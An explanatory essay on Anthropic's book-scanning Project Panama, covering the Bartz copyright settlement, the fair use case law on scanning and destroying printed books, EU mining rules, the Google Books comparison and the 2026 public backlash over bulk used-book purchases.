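Many objectors thought the amount was too low. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Martínez-Olguín replied that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing, or won and spent years defending the award on appeal. By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3%.

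She also cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.5 million. The writer Courtney Milan calculated that $3,127 would remain for each claimed book after fees and expenses. Writer Beware, which published the calculation, explains that an author and a publisher who both still have rights in a book normally get half each. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, the first payments, of about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November 2026.

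### What the $1.5 billion did not pay for

The settlement covers only books that Anthropic downloaded from LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror, not the books it scanned. The plaintiffs had asked Alsup to let copyright owners of the scanned books sue as a separate group, but he refused in his July 2025 order. He had already ruled that both the scanning and the training were fair use, so the group would have had little to claim.

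Kirk Wallace Johnson's books show the difference. Anthropic bought and scanned all three of those in the lawsuit:

- *The Feather Thief* meets the conditions for payment, because Anthropic had also downloaded it from both pirate libraries and its copyright was registered in time.
- *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* does not, because the only pirated copy the authors' expert found came from Books3, and Alsup had refused to let the owners of books in that collection sue as a group.
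- *The Fishermen and the Dragon* does not either, because the expert found it only among the scanned books.

One objector asked Martínez-Olguín to stop Anthropic from training on scanned books. She answered that this went beyond the settlement.

The settlement may still prevent some lawsuits over scanning. Owners of the listed books gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of those books, but not claims over what Claude writes or anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. The wording is broad enough that Johnson's company, which owns the copyright in *The Feather Thief*, probably cannot now sue over the scan of that book. Owners of unlisted books did not give up any claims.

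The settlement money was not a fee for training, although news reports often describe it that way. Alsup had ruled that training was fair use, and Anthropic stated in the settlement that it had not used files from LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror to train any model it released commercially.

### How much weight the ruling carries

Publishers Weekly called the Bartz order the first substantive judicial decision on AI training and copyright. Silicon Canals explains that the settlement left the fair use ruling intact, but that the ruling does not bind judges in other cases. Even another judge in Alsup's courthouse could reach the opposite conclusion about the same kind of scanning.

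Judges will have opportunities to do so. Reuters counts dozens of copyright lawsuits against AI companies, and Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have sued Anthropic separately.

Lawyers for AI companies can still cite Alsup's reasoning. His ruling on training is probably more useful to them, because both sides argued that question at length and he answered each of the authors' objections. His ruling on format change is less tested because the authors barely contested it, and it relies partly on remarks about microfilm that do not appear in the Texaco opinion. It also depends on facts that may not hold for other companies. A company that sold its scans or passed them to a business partner would need a different defence.

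## Whether the law required the books to be destroyed

Judge Alsup did not rule that Anthropic had to destroy its books. He found that the scanning was fair use on facts that included the destruction, and he did not say what he would have decided if the company had kept the paper copies. Destroying the books helped Anthropic in his court, but other judges might give it no weight. A company that scans books only to train a model may have a defence that does not depend on destroying them.

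### Three views of the destruction

The Bartz order can easily be read as a rule that a company may scan a printed book if it then destroys the original. Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025), a law firm's summary for AI developers, describes the destruction as "a key consideration" in Alsup's conclusion. Alsup's wording partly supports this reading. He noted how unusual it was that one copy had "entirely replaced" another, and he treated the scan as if it were the printed book, still in Anthropic's library. If Anthropic had also kept the paper copy, the scan would have been an addition to the library.

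But Alsup also called the scanning "even more clearly transformative" than Google's, which was lawful even though it left an extra copy. An extra copy therefore does not always make scanning unlawful. His ruling also did not cause the destruction, because Anthropic chose to cut up its books more than a year earlier, when cutting was already faster. Its lawyers may have foreseen the argument about replacement, but nothing in the order suggests that they asked for the paper to be pulped.

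The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, thinks the destruction is legally irrelevant because the scanning was infringement either way. Keith Kupferschmid wrote in its *AI Developers’ Trail of Book Destruction* in August 2026 that the first sale rule lets the owner of a book throw it away, but that scanning makes a new copy and destroying the old one does not undo that. Copyhype (2026), a copyright law blog, endorsed the article the next day and denied that the law has a "loophole" for people who scan a book and destroy it.

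Kupferschmid is right about first sale, and Alsup did not disagree, since he excused the scan as fair use rather than under first sale. The dispute is over whether replacing a copy can be fair use.

Kupferschmid also argued that public anger and the loss of rare books should count against the companies, since judges may consider the public interest. This argument is harder to win because copyright protects what an author wrote and gives the author little control over what happens to a particular printed copy. Congress has let artists prevent the destruction of some paintings and sculptures "of recognized stature", but it left books out of that law. A judge could regret the destruction of a rare book and still find no harm to the author's copyright.

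He said the Google decision was different because Google returned the books and did not give copies to the public. The judges in that case relied on how little the public could see, not on the return of the books. That reasoning also helps Anthropic, which showed its scans to nobody outside the company.

Anthropic took a third view, that fair use for training also covered the scanning. On this argument it could have kept every book.

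### The earlier cases on copying and replacing

Kupferschmid cited five cases against Alsup's ruling and listed three of them under the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings Alsup had to follow. Only two of the three, the Napster case and one about the film service VidAngel, come from that court. A trial judge in New York decided the third, which is about the music service MP3.com. That decision does not bind California judges, although the Ninth Circuit has quoted it with approval. The other two cases come from the Second Circuit, whose rulings do not bind California judges either. Of the five cases, Alsup discussed only Napster in his analysis of the format change.

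MP3.com and VidAngel had both paid for the discs they copied. In *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc.*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2000) described how MP3.com bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them onto its servers. Subscribers who proved they owned a CD by putting it into a computer for a few seconds could then play MP3.com's copy from anywhere. The company called this a "space shift", which Rakoff thought was only another way of saying that MP3.com was retransmitting the music in a different medium.

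VidAngel bought DVDs and Blu-ray discs, copied one disc of each title and kept the discs in a locked vault. A customer bought a disc for $20, watched a stream with the objectionable scenes filtered out, and normally sold the disc back within hours, so a film cost a dollar or two a night. VidAngel had mailed only four discs to customers. Hurwitz (2017), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. VidAngel, Inc*, held that owning a disc gave the company no right to reproduce the film. He added that the reported decisions "unanimously reject the view that space-shifting is fair use".

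That sentence is the Alliance's best authority against Alsup. Kupferschmid was one of the lawyers on a brief that the Alliance filed in the case. But Judge Andrew Hurwitz also said that VidAngel would lose even if space-shifting could be fair use, because it was selling streams of films. He was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so he had to decide only whether the film studios were likely to win. Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, agreed that VidAngel should lose but said the panel "went off the rails" when it cast doubt on space-shifting in general. It said the judges should simply have contrasted a commercial streaming service with a person who copies a film for personal use. Anthropic fits neither description, because it is a business that copied millions of books but did not stream them.

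Alsup should have addressed VidAngel, since it came from the court above him. He may have left it out because the plaintiffs said so little about the format change.

Kupferschmid's other two cases bear more directly on destruction. *Capitol Records, LLC v. Redigi Inc* (Leval, 2018) considered a marketplace for second-hand iTunes songs. ReDigi's software split each song into blocks of about 4,000 bytes. It copied one block, deleted that block from the seller's computer and sent the copy to ReDigi's server before starting the next, so the complete song never existed in two places at once.

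ReDigi argued that it had moved the song without copying it. Judge Pierre Leval disagreed, because the song ended up on a new physical device, which made it a new copy under the statute. He wrote that the "counterbalancing destruction" of the old copy did not allow judges to ignore the new one. The ruling supports Kupferschmid's point that scanning a book and pulping it still involves a reproduction.

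A reproduction can still be fair use, and Leval considered that question separately. ReDigi lost because it ran a market where buyers could get the record companies' songs for less, and a used digital file is as good as a new one. In a footnote, Leval wrote that if ReDigi had copied a customer's music only to store it for that customer, the copying "would likely be fair use". Anthropic's scanning resembles that kind of storage more than resale, since the owner ended up with one copy in a new place and did not sell it. Kupferschmid cited the case as proof that replacing a copy and destroying the original is not fair use, but the footnote suggests that it sometimes is.

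The Second Circuit's 2024 decision in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* is a bigger problem for Anthropic. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, scanned printed books, mostly from Better World Books, which later supplied Anthropic. It stored the paper copies in shipping containers and lent the scans online, normally to one reader at a time for each printed copy that it or a partner library kept out of circulation. For about twelve weeks in 2020, while schools and libraries were closed, it let up to 10,000 people borrow the same scan at once.

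The Archive defended its usual practice in much the way that Alsup later defended Anthropic's, by arguing that one digital copy stood in for one printed book. The judges rejected this and held that turning a printed book into a digital one is "a derivative use rather than a transformative one", even if each loan is matched to a printed copy. To explain why, they quoted Leval's remark about destruction. He had used it to show that ReDigi made a copy, but they applied it to fair use. A trial judge in New York would therefore find it hard to follow Alsup in calling a plain format change transformative.

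### Whether keeping the scans private is enough

In all five cases, people outside the company received the work. MP3.com and VidAngel streamed it to subscribers, Napster's users passed songs to strangers, ReDigi's customers bought songs from one another, and the Internet Archive's readers borrowed about 70,000 books a day. Nobody outside Anthropic received its scans, which matters because outsiders who get a copy may stop buying the original. About half of VidAngel's customers, for example, said they would have watched the films without filters.

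Keeping copies private is not a complete defence, though. Texaco's researchers copied journal articles for their own use, the copies stayed inside the company, and Texaco still lost in court. Kupferschmid did not cite that case, but it's in some ways closer to Anthropic's than any of the five he cited. Texaco made extra copies so that more of its staff could have the same article, and publishers already sold licences for this. Anthropic could reply that it replaced each book with a file and ended up with no more copies than it had bought.

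Alsup accepted that reply, but counting copies is a crude test for digital files. Hundreds of engineers could open Anthropic's file of *The Feather Thief*, several of them at once, while only one person at a time can comfortably read a paperback. The file could therefore have more readers than the paperback it replaced, even though pulping the paperback kept the number of copies at one.

### Training as a separate defence

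Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same federal district as Alsup, decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after the Bartz order. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading pirated books to train its Llama models. Alsup had treated Anthropic's library and its training as separate uses, but Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training. He considered that purpose highly transformative and ruled for Meta.

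Meta downloaded pirated books to train its models, so it had no printed copies to destroy. If that can be fair use, scanning a purchased book for the same purpose ought to be easier to defend, whether or not the printed copy is destroyed.

An older line of Ninth Circuit cases supports the same conclusion. As the Northern District of California recounted in the Bartz order, the software company Accolade bought Sega game cartridges and copied their code to learn how to make compatible games. The Ninth Circuit allowed this without requiring Accolade to destroy the cartridges, and it later allowed similar copying of Sony's PlayStation software. But the VidAngel panel limited those rulings to copying that gives access to parts of a program that copyright does not protect. Anthropic wanted Johnson's book for its prose, much of which copyright does protect.

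*Kadrey* is also a weaker precedent than its result suggests. Chhabria wrote that Meta won because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence. He rejected Alsup's comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write, and he thought authors would often win if they could show that AI-written books were flooding the market and cutting their sales. Destroying the paper copies would not prevent that harm.

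The law professor Marketa Trimble, as summarised by Copyhype, argues that AI companies need an enormous number of works but seldom need any particular one, so they may struggle to justify copying a given author's book. Alsup started from the same fact but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that any one book was about as reasonable a choice as the next. No statute settles which inference a judge should draw.

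The training defence also covers only the books that a company uses, for as long as it needs them, so it could not cover Anthropic's whole library. A company could avoid this problem by deleting each scan after training and keeping the printed book, which would leave it with one copy, as Anthropic had, but on paper. In an earlier image search case that Alsup discussed, the search company similarly deleted the full-sized pictures once it had made small ones. AI companies have a practical reason to keep the scans, though, because they will want the same text for their next model.

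### One book handled five ways

The table assumes that a company scans one copy of *The Feather Thief*. It counts lasting copies but not the temporary ones that software makes during training. "Google" means the Google decision, "Bartz" means Alsup's ruling, and the other names refer to the cases above.

| What the company does | Copies left | Ruling that helps most | Ruling that hurts most |
|---|---|---|---|
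| Scans its own copy and pulps the paper | One: the scan | Bartz, on format change | Hachette |
| Scans its own copy and stores the paper | Two, both with the company | Kadrey, if the scan is for training | Texaco |
| Scans its own copy and resells the paper | Two: the company's scan and the buyer's book | Kadrey, if the scan is for training | ReDigi |
| Scans a library's copy for training | Two: the company's scan and the library's book | Kadrey | Texaco, if the company keeps the scan for general use |
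| Scans a library's copy for search | Two, or three if the library also gets a file | Google | Hachette, if the company shows whole books |

A company that pulps the book can rely fully on Alsup's reasoning, though a judge who preferred *Hachette* would say the scan was never transformative.

If the company stores the paper book in a warehouse and never opens the box, Johnson is no worse off than if it had pulped the book, because either way the company has bought one copy and can search one file. Alsup might have allowed this too, but he could not have written that one copy had replaced the other. VidAngel kept its originals in a vault and the Internet Archive kept its own in shipping containers, and both still lost in court, although both were also sending copies to the public.

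Reselling the paper is riskier. First sale allows the company to sell the book, but not to keep a copy of what it sold. If five AI companies want *The Feather Thief* and each pulps its copy after scanning, they have to buy five copies, but if each sells the paper to the next, they can all scan the same one. Destroying the paper prevents companies from sharing a purchase in this way. ReDigi had a similar weakness. It claimed to remove a seller's duplicates, but its software could not find a song that the seller had saved on an unconnected thumb drive.

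Giving the book to a library would leave two copies, just as selling it would, because the company would keep its scan and the library would have the paper book. Many critics of Project Panama would have preferred this, but under Alsup's reasoning it is legally riskier than pulping. A judge might well be more lenient towards a gift, since the company would gain nothing from it, but a cautious lawyer could still advise against it.

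Kupferschmid blames the ruling for the spread of destructive scanning and says other developers are now copying Anthropic's method. The ruling does give them a legal reason to pulp their books, but cutting books apart also makes scanning much faster, and Kupferschmid offers no evidence about which reason matters more to them.

A company that borrows books for training cannot use Alsup's format change reasoning, because it has no copies of its own to replace. It would have to argue that the training made the scanning fair use. Alsup did not decide whether Anthropic could lawfully have scanned borrowed books. If Google has trained its models on its library scans, as some people suspect, it may one day have to argue that scanning borrowed books for training is lawful.

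Scanning a borrowed copy for search has the strongest support, since an appeals court has approved it. Leval wrote both that decision and the one against ReDigi. He allowed Google's scanning even though it increased the number of copies, but ruled against ReDigi, whose system was designed to leave the number unchanged. Both decisions depended on whether the new copy competed with the original, so he probably would have given less weight than Alsup did to Anthropic's shredding of the paper copies.

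### American courts in late 2026

The law on training is unsettled. Lee (2025), a law professor at Santa Clara University, discussed Alsup's and Chhabria's rulings before a Senate subcommittee a few weeks after their release and called the issue a "novel question of law". Kupferschmid had counted more than 130 cases about AI training by August 2026. Neither his article nor Copyhype's endorsement mentions an appeals ruling on the subject, and he and Copyhype would surely have cited one that favoured authors.

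The trial judge in the Delaware case about a legal search tool ruled against the AI developer, and an appeal reached the Third Circuit in April 2025. That court's rulings bind trial judges only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The appeal is also an imperfect test for a model like Claude, because the search tool generated no new text, and it does not involve scanning paper.

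Kupferschmid expects an appeals court to eventually overturn Alsup's ruling on scanning. That is unlikely to happen in *Bartz* itself, because the parties settled and the remaining appeals are about the settlement. Another court could still reject Alsup's reasoning. At least one later complaint against Anthropic lists the scanning of purchased books alongside the piracy. If those plaintiffs rely heavily on *VidAngel* and *Hachette*, the judge will have to answer arguments that the *Bartz* plaintiffs barely made.

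Techstrong Research's *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026) complains that the US government wants publishers' copyright to "take a back seat" to the AI industry's needs. Congress could change the law to suit the industry, but until it does, judges have to apply the same four fair use factors.

### Purchased books under EU law

The European Union has no general fair use rule. Its copyright law lists specific exceptions, and the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market added two for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text to find patterns and other information. Article 3 covers universities, libraries and similar bodies doing scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out of it. Article 4 allows everyone else, including companies, to copy works for mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not expressly reserved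 that right.

Neither article requires anyone to destroy a printed book. A company in Paris that bought a copy of *The Feather Thief* would have lawful access to it and could keep the book after scanning it. Article 4 lets the company keep the scan only as long as it needs the file for mining. Anthropic's plan to keep every file "forever" in a general research library would be hard to fit within that limit, even though it had paid for the books.

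The Paris company would also have to check whether the copyright owner had opted out. For material on the internet, the owner should normally do this in a form that software can read. For other works, the directive's preamble allows a contract or a public statement. In October 2024 Penguin Random House, whose imprint Viking published *The Feather Thief* in 2018, began adding a notice to new books and reprints that reserves them from text and data mining under Article 4. A used copy from 2018 would not contain the notice, but a reprint made after the change should. It is less clear whether the reprint's notice also covers somebody who scans the older copy. The opt-out applies to the work, which suggests that it does, but a buyer of the older copy might never see it.

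The directive defines mining as the analysis of text "in digital form", and a printed book is not in digital form until somebody scans it. A company would argue that the scan is a copy made for the purpose of mining. This reading is sensible because the exception would otherwise be of little use for older books, but a publisher could dispute it.

Alsup's idea that one copy simply replaced another might not succeed in Europe. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Allposters, a company that bought paper posters of famous paintings and used a chemical process to transfer the ink onto canvas. This left the paper blank, so there was still only one copy of the picture. The court nevertheless held that the canvas was a new object and that the copyright owners could object to its sale. The case is not an exact parallel because Allposters, unlike Anthropic, was selling to the public.

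Whether training a language model counts as mining is also disputed. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 opt-outs, which implies that the exception covers at least some training. But in November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover the memorised text. Under that ruling, a company that bought a book, scanned it for mining and respected every opt-out could still infringe copyright if its model stored the book's sentences and could reproduce them.

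## How the public received each project

Google announced the Library Project publicly, and authors, publishers, foreign governments and some librarians attacked it for years. People learned about Project Panama from court papers because Anthropic had not announced it. Public anger over Panama grew most sharply in July and August 2026, more than a year after Judge Alsup described the cutting and scanning in the Bartz order.

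### Google's announcement and its first critics

Google's internal code name for the plan was Project Ocean. When Google announced it in December 2004, staff at the first five libraries helped make the case for it. "This is the day the world changes," John Wilkin, a librarian at Michigan, told the Associated Press. Michael Keller, who ran Stanford's libraries, told *The New York Times* that most of the world's knowledge would be online within two decades, and that he hoped people could read it for free.

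Other librarians disagreed. Within days Michael Gorman, the president-elect of the American Library Association, attacked the project in a *Los Angeles Times* article called "Google and God's Mind". He argued that a scholarly book develops its case from beginning to end, so someone who reads a single paragraph gains information but little understanding. He thought digitising whole libraries was a waste of money. He was right about the limits of reading a single paragraph, but the same objection applies to a book's index, which readers also use to find single pages.

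In May 2005 the Association of American University Presses sent Google a letter with 16 questions and warned of copyright infringement "on a massive scale". Some of its members were the publishing arms of universities that were lending Google their books.

That August, Google stopped scanning in-copyright library books until November so that publishers could send it lists of titles to leave out. The pause, perhaps meant as a concession, made the publishers angrier. Patricia Schroeder, the president of their trade association, complained that Google was turning "every principle of copyright law on its ear" by making owners responsible for preventing infringement. The Authors Guild sued in September, and five large publishers sued in October. The publishers settled in 2012, on terms that let them withdraw their scanned books.

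In February 2006, Mary Sue Coleman, the president of the University of Michigan, defended Google Books in a speech to the publishers' association. She called it "Google, the Khmer Rouge and the Public Good", after the regime that wrecked Cambodia's national library. She presented scanning as the remedy for the destruction of books, arguing that digital copies protect them against war and disaster.

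Novelists worried about the book as an object. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, had imagined in *The New York Times Magazine* that scanning would merge all books into one linked text, and readers would take the pieces they wanted. The novelist John Updike hated the idea. He told booksellers at a convention in May 2006 to "defend your lonely forts".

### European fears of an American library

Jean-Noël Jeanneney, who ran the French national library, objected to Google's project in *Le Monde* in January 2005. He feared that an American search engine would decide which books people found first and so influence how they saw history. He worried, for example, that someone who relied on Google to learn about the French Revolution might find British fiction such as *The Scarlet Pimpernel*, in which a gallant English aristocrat rescues people from the guillotine, and never reach Victor Hugo's account.

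President Jacques Chirac took up the cause, and that spring he and five other European leaders asked the European Commission to support a European digital library. The library opened as Europeana in November 2008 and crashed on its first day because so many people tried to use it.

Jeanneney's fear had some basis, since all of Google's first partner libraries were in the United States or Britain. But these held books in many languages, and libraries in Madrid, Munich and Lyon later joined. There was an uproar in 2009 when the French press reported that the national library, under Jeanneney's successor, was negotiating with Google. That December, President Nicolas Sarkozy said France would not let a large company, however friendly or American, strip it of its heritage, and he promised €750 million of public money for digitisation.

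That same month, a Paris court, applying French law, ordered Google to pay €300,000 to the publishing group La Martinière for scanning its books without permission.

### The settlement and the later regret

The settlement that Google and the authors announced in October 2008 would have given readers access to far more of the scanned books, but it also drew more opposition to the project. Robert Darnton, the director of Harvard's library, worried in *The New York Review of Books* in February 2009 that Google might steeply raise the price of subscriptions to its database, since nobody else would have one. Publishers of scientific journals had done the same once university libraries depended on their journals. Harvard had lent books to Google from the start, but it declined to take part in the settlement's plans for in-copyright works.

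The French and German governments filed objections to the deal, and the US Department of Justice warned the court about its effect on competition. Microsoft, Amazon and Yahoo joined the Internet Archive in a group that opposed it. These companies competed with Google and had commercial reasons to object, but a group of authors that included the novelists Michael Chabon and Jonathan Lethem objected because they feared that Google would keep records of what people read. Ursula K. Le Guin resigned from the Authors Guild, which she accused of deciding to "deal with the devil", and collected more than 300 authors' signatures on a petition. About 6,800 members of the class opted out.

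The Google Books settlement also had supporters, including the National Federation of the Blind, which backed it because it would have given blind readers access to millions of books they could not otherwise read.

In 2005 critics had accused Google of taking too much from authors, but after Judge Chin rejected the settlement, opinion slowly shifted, and later critics mostly regretted that the public had received so little. Somers, writing in *The Atlantic* in 2017, described a database that almost nobody was allowed to read. He noted that many of the scholars and librarians who had fought the settlement were relieved when it failed, because they thought they had prevented a disaster. Asterisk has since made a similar complaint about the locked collection.

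Google Books also met with hostility, mostly from organised groups with something at stake: authors, publishers, competitors and national libraries. They argued about permission, money and control. People who wanted to look something up had little reason to complain about a free search engine.

### The first reports of Project Panama

The press began comparing Anthropic with Google almost as soon as Alsup ruled. *Anthropic destroyed millions of print books to build its AI models*, an article on the technology site Ars Technica, contrasted Anthropic's use of cutting machines with Google's practice of photographing borrowed books and returning them. It also described the first sale rule as Anthropic's "workaround" for licensing, which was only partly right because that rule does not cover scanning.

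Anyone following the case in June 2025 could have known that Anthropic had cut up millions of books, but the reaction seems to have been modest. Most reports focused on the ruling about training and on the pirated files, and by autumn coverage had moved to the $1.5 billion settlement.

The documents unsealed in January 2026 revealed the project's name and its secrecy. Price quotes the planning document that the *Washington Post* found among them. The sentence "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this" comes right after the stated aim of scanning all the world's books.

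Anthropic's staff wanted Project Panama to stay unknown, and it did until a lawsuit exposed it. One possible reason for the secrecy is that the company was buying millions of used books, and sellers can charge more when they know there is a large buyer. Google was secretive about its equipment and contracts, but it told the public that it was scanning books, and authors could look up whether theirs were included.

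Writers and the book trade noticed. The following month, Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn’t want us to know* mentioned the secrecy in its headline and joked that at least one AI company was now ripping off books literally as well as metaphorically. The subject reached a mass audience only five months after that.

### The outcry of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*, a story by its co-founder Emanuel Maiberg about ISBNdb, a company that runs a large database of books. The story quotes ISBNdb's sales pitch: "The world's best AI training data is sitting on a shelf." ISBNdb offered to obtain printed books in bulk for AI companies and promoted older ones because no machine could have written them. It also warned potential clients that "the optics problem is real".

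The story spread widely on X. Maiberg later complained in 404 Media that most people had seen it through a post from an "engagement farming account" that misrepresented his article and did not link to it properly. He said this had confused people about what was happening.

A post of 29 July, reprinted by The Spectator, claimed that companies were buying "used and rare books" and that every scanned book "disappears from the physical world permanently". This is true of the copy that is cut up, but not of the book in the sense most people would understand, because a popular title has thousands of other copies. A video of machines slicing off spines circulated at about the same time, and it was probably the first time many people had seen the process.

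According to 404 Media, ISBNdb withdrew the offer on 30 July, described it as "a test of market interest", and denied that it had ever bought, scanned or sold a book. If the denial is true, the outcry began with a story about a service that never operated, although Anthropic had already scanned books.

Some of the articles that followed also misstated the law. Gizmodo's *Used Booksellers Are Racking Up Huge Sales* said that Anthropic was "obligated to destroy books", and GeekWire described cutting the spine as what made the scanning legal. Alsup had given weight to the destruction but had not required it. The mistake makes Anthropic look less responsible for its choice to destroy the books and makes copyright law look absurd.

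### Anonymous orders for used books

Jessica DuPont, who runs Half Moon Used Books in Troy, New York, told Hell Gate that she normally received one or two orders a month through the online marketplace Alibris. In March 2026 she began to get as many as 60 a day, from buyers with names such as "Green Parrot Project" and "Scan PB". They wanted obscure academic works, including a volume of commentaries on the Greek philosopher Theophrastus. The orders kept coming after she raised her prices by 10%, then stopped after two months.

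DuPont earned about $38,000 from these sales after Alibris took its 20% commission, so the buyers paid roughly $47,500. The money let her keep her two assistants after a bad year. She suspected the books were going to an AI company for scanning and felt guilty about it, but said she might do the same again.

Alibris told her only that the orders came from a new client and that it did not know where the books ended up. TechSpot found a similar explanation on Alibris's forum, where the company's director of client services attributed the increase to "a couple of new bulk buyers."

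Dealers elsewhere described the same pattern. Stuart Manley of Barter Books in England told the BBC, as relayed by Gizmodo, that one recent order had brought in as much as the shop usually makes in a week. The Next Web's *Booksellers fear their rarest books are being pulped to feed AI* summarises a *Guardian* report from Australia, where one order combined a 1970s soil mechanics manual with a $9 book of poetry that had sat unsold for 20 years. That combination would be unlikely from a collector but plausible from a company gathering as much varied text as it could.

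Many of the Australian orders came from Zoom Books, a Canadian company that calls itself a book recycler. Zoom Books says it resells books intact, does not digitise them, and recycles only those it cannot place. It would not say whether it sells intact books to AI companies, because of confidentiality agreements. Anthropic says it has never bought from Zoom Books. None of the Australian sellers had proof that anyone had destroyed their books.

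The size and oddity of these orders make AI companies plausible buyers, and The Atlantic thought so too, though it was not certain. Even if AI companies placed the orders, Anthropic may not have been among them. It became associated with the practice because a lawsuit had exposed its documents, so it was natural for a dealer such as DuPont to think of it first. Other companies may have been doing the same thing without being sued.

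### The book that went to Amazon

Maiberg found one of those companies by mailing it a tracking device. In July 2026, a bookseller told him about an order for around 1,000 books on Biblio, another online marketplace. 404 Media supplied an Apple AirTag, a disc that can be located through nearby iPhones, to hide in one of the books.

According to GeekWire, the book flew from California to Milwaukee and spent two weeks in a warehouse outside Kenosha, Wisconsin. A truck then took it west, with an overnight stop in Colorado, to an Amazon building in Las Vegas. The signal came from the building's north end, which houses a separate operation called VGT3. Maiberg had been puzzled at first because most of the building prints books to order. The logo at VGT3's entrance, according to 404 Media, is a dinosaur baring its teeth and holding a book.

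Amazon workers had described the cutting and scanning on an online forum, and one of them later gave 404 Media an anonymous interview. This employee had unpacked new and used books, including Japanese books still sealed in plastic, volumes from the University of London, and papers once presented to the British Parliament. Staff put duplicates and unwanted books in tall boxes, supposedly to return them to the sellers. The employee doubted the books were returned, because people threw them in carelessly and the boxes stood next to the cutting machines.

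A tracked parcel, several workers' posts and an interview are good evidence that Amazon cuts up books. The evidence about its reasons is less direct. The employee first heard that the scans were for the Kindle, Amazon's e-reader, but did not believe it. Amazon says only that it buys books to "help develop and improve the products and services our customers use". GeekWire considered whether the scans might be for Amazon's older feature that lets shoppers search inside a book, but publishers supply the files for that. Training AI models is the most likely explanation, though Amazon has not confirmed it.

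The table separates what is known about each buyer from what people suspect.

| Buyer | What the evidence shows | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own documents describe buying, cutting up and scanning millions of books | Whether it placed any of the anonymous orders of 2026 |
| Amazon | A tracked book reached its Las Vegas site, where workers describe cutting and scanning | Whether it trains AI models on the scans |
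| 2077AI | It asked Dutch dealers for quotes on 3,001 titles, for shipment to China | Whether it bought any, and what it wanted them for |
| Zoom Books | It placed many of the unusual orders in Australia | Whether it sells books on to AI companies |
| Bulk buyers on Alibris | A manager there confirmed that they exist | Who they are |

### What critics and defenders argued

Brown, the bookseller who surveyed his colleagues, made one of the better-informed cases against Anthropic. He had no objection in principle to scanning, but he complained that Turvey had come from Google's project, knew how to scan a book without harming it, and could have gone down as "one of the greatest preservers of books in history". Brown thought a company that spends billions on data centres should have found "a few extra million" to keep the books whole. That would have cost more than he thought, but Anthropic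 could probably still have afforded it.

A Spectator writer wished Anthropic had given the books to libraries, charities or second-hand shops. Many readers would agree, although giving the books away would have been legally riskier than pulping them.

Gonzales (2026), in the *Washington Monthly* article *Burning the Past to Build the Future*, pointed out the irony that AI companies want old books for their human writing while their own products make human writing harder to find. This description fits the ISBNdb sales pitch very well but Anthropic's documented motives less closely, because the Bartz order does not mention a fear of machine-written text.

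Defenders had a good answer to critics who had also condemned the piracy. In an article for *Reason* summarised by ITIF, Jack Nicastro argued that buying and scanning printed books helps AI companies comply with copyright law. Authors and publishers had complained, with reason, that Anthropic took millions of books without paying. Anthropic later bought books at the market price from sellers who were free to refuse. Sellers such as DuPont used this kind of money to keep people employed. Bruggeman's point that librarians and dealers routinely throw books away also supports this defence.

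Derek Walker, who owns a bookshop in Edinburgh, distinguished serious losses from trivial ones by how many copies of a book survive and where they are, details the viral posts left out. In Gizmodo's account of his BBC interview, he imagined an academic book printed in 100 copies, 75 of which are in libraries. It would be very rare on the market, but readers would lose little if one of the other copies were destroyed. He had also sold the only known surviving copy of an eighteenth-century edition, which nobody could replace.

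Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026) reports that more than a dozen groups, including the Consumer Federation of America, joined a request for a Federal Trade Commission investigation. They argued that destroying books leaves new companies short of material, but did not ask for limits on AI training. A critic quoted by Common Dreams warned that the richest companies could become the "sole holders of humanity's written works".

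That last fear is exaggerated as long as libraries keep their books. The narrower claim that later buyers will pay more for scarce titles is plausible. Google's critics had a stronger version of the same argument in 2009 because of the settlement's terms on orphan books. Anthropic has no comparable protection from its rivals, which can order the same paperbacks from the same warehouses, as Amazon seems to be doing.

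Professional bodies were calmer than the people posting online. Susan Benne, executive director of the Antiquarian Booksellers' Association of America, told Kiowa County Press that she and other members had not heard of anyone buying rare books solely to train AI, though she understood why the idea upset people. *Research Library Collections and AI* notes that the Library Copyright Alliance, which represents American library associations, considers AI training fair use. The Alliance took that position in 2023, before Project Panama began, so it does not imply approval of cutting up books. But the position put librarians closer to the AI companies than to the Authors Guild on the main copyright question, much as many of them had sided with Google.

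### Why the reactions differed

The destruction of the books is the obvious explanation for much of the reaction to Project Panama. The Atlantic wrote that the idea of an AI company destroying books had "sent a bolt through the collective psyche", and linked it to authoritarian regimes and the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Brown noticed that even people who do not read are reluctant to throw a book away. This feeling is older than AI. In 1996 Nicholson Baker caused a public row over books discarded by San Francisco's library, with no technology company involved.

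But the timing shows that destroying the books was not enough by itself to cause most of the outrage. The public could read about the cutting in a judge's ruling in June 2025, but most of the outrage came 13 months later. In between, people learned that Anthropic had tried to hide the project. Then they saw video of the blades, read (often wrongly) that the books were rare, and heard from local booksellers about mysterious orders. News that a local shop was selling 60 books a day to "Green Parrot Project" is harder to ignore than a sentence in a ruling.

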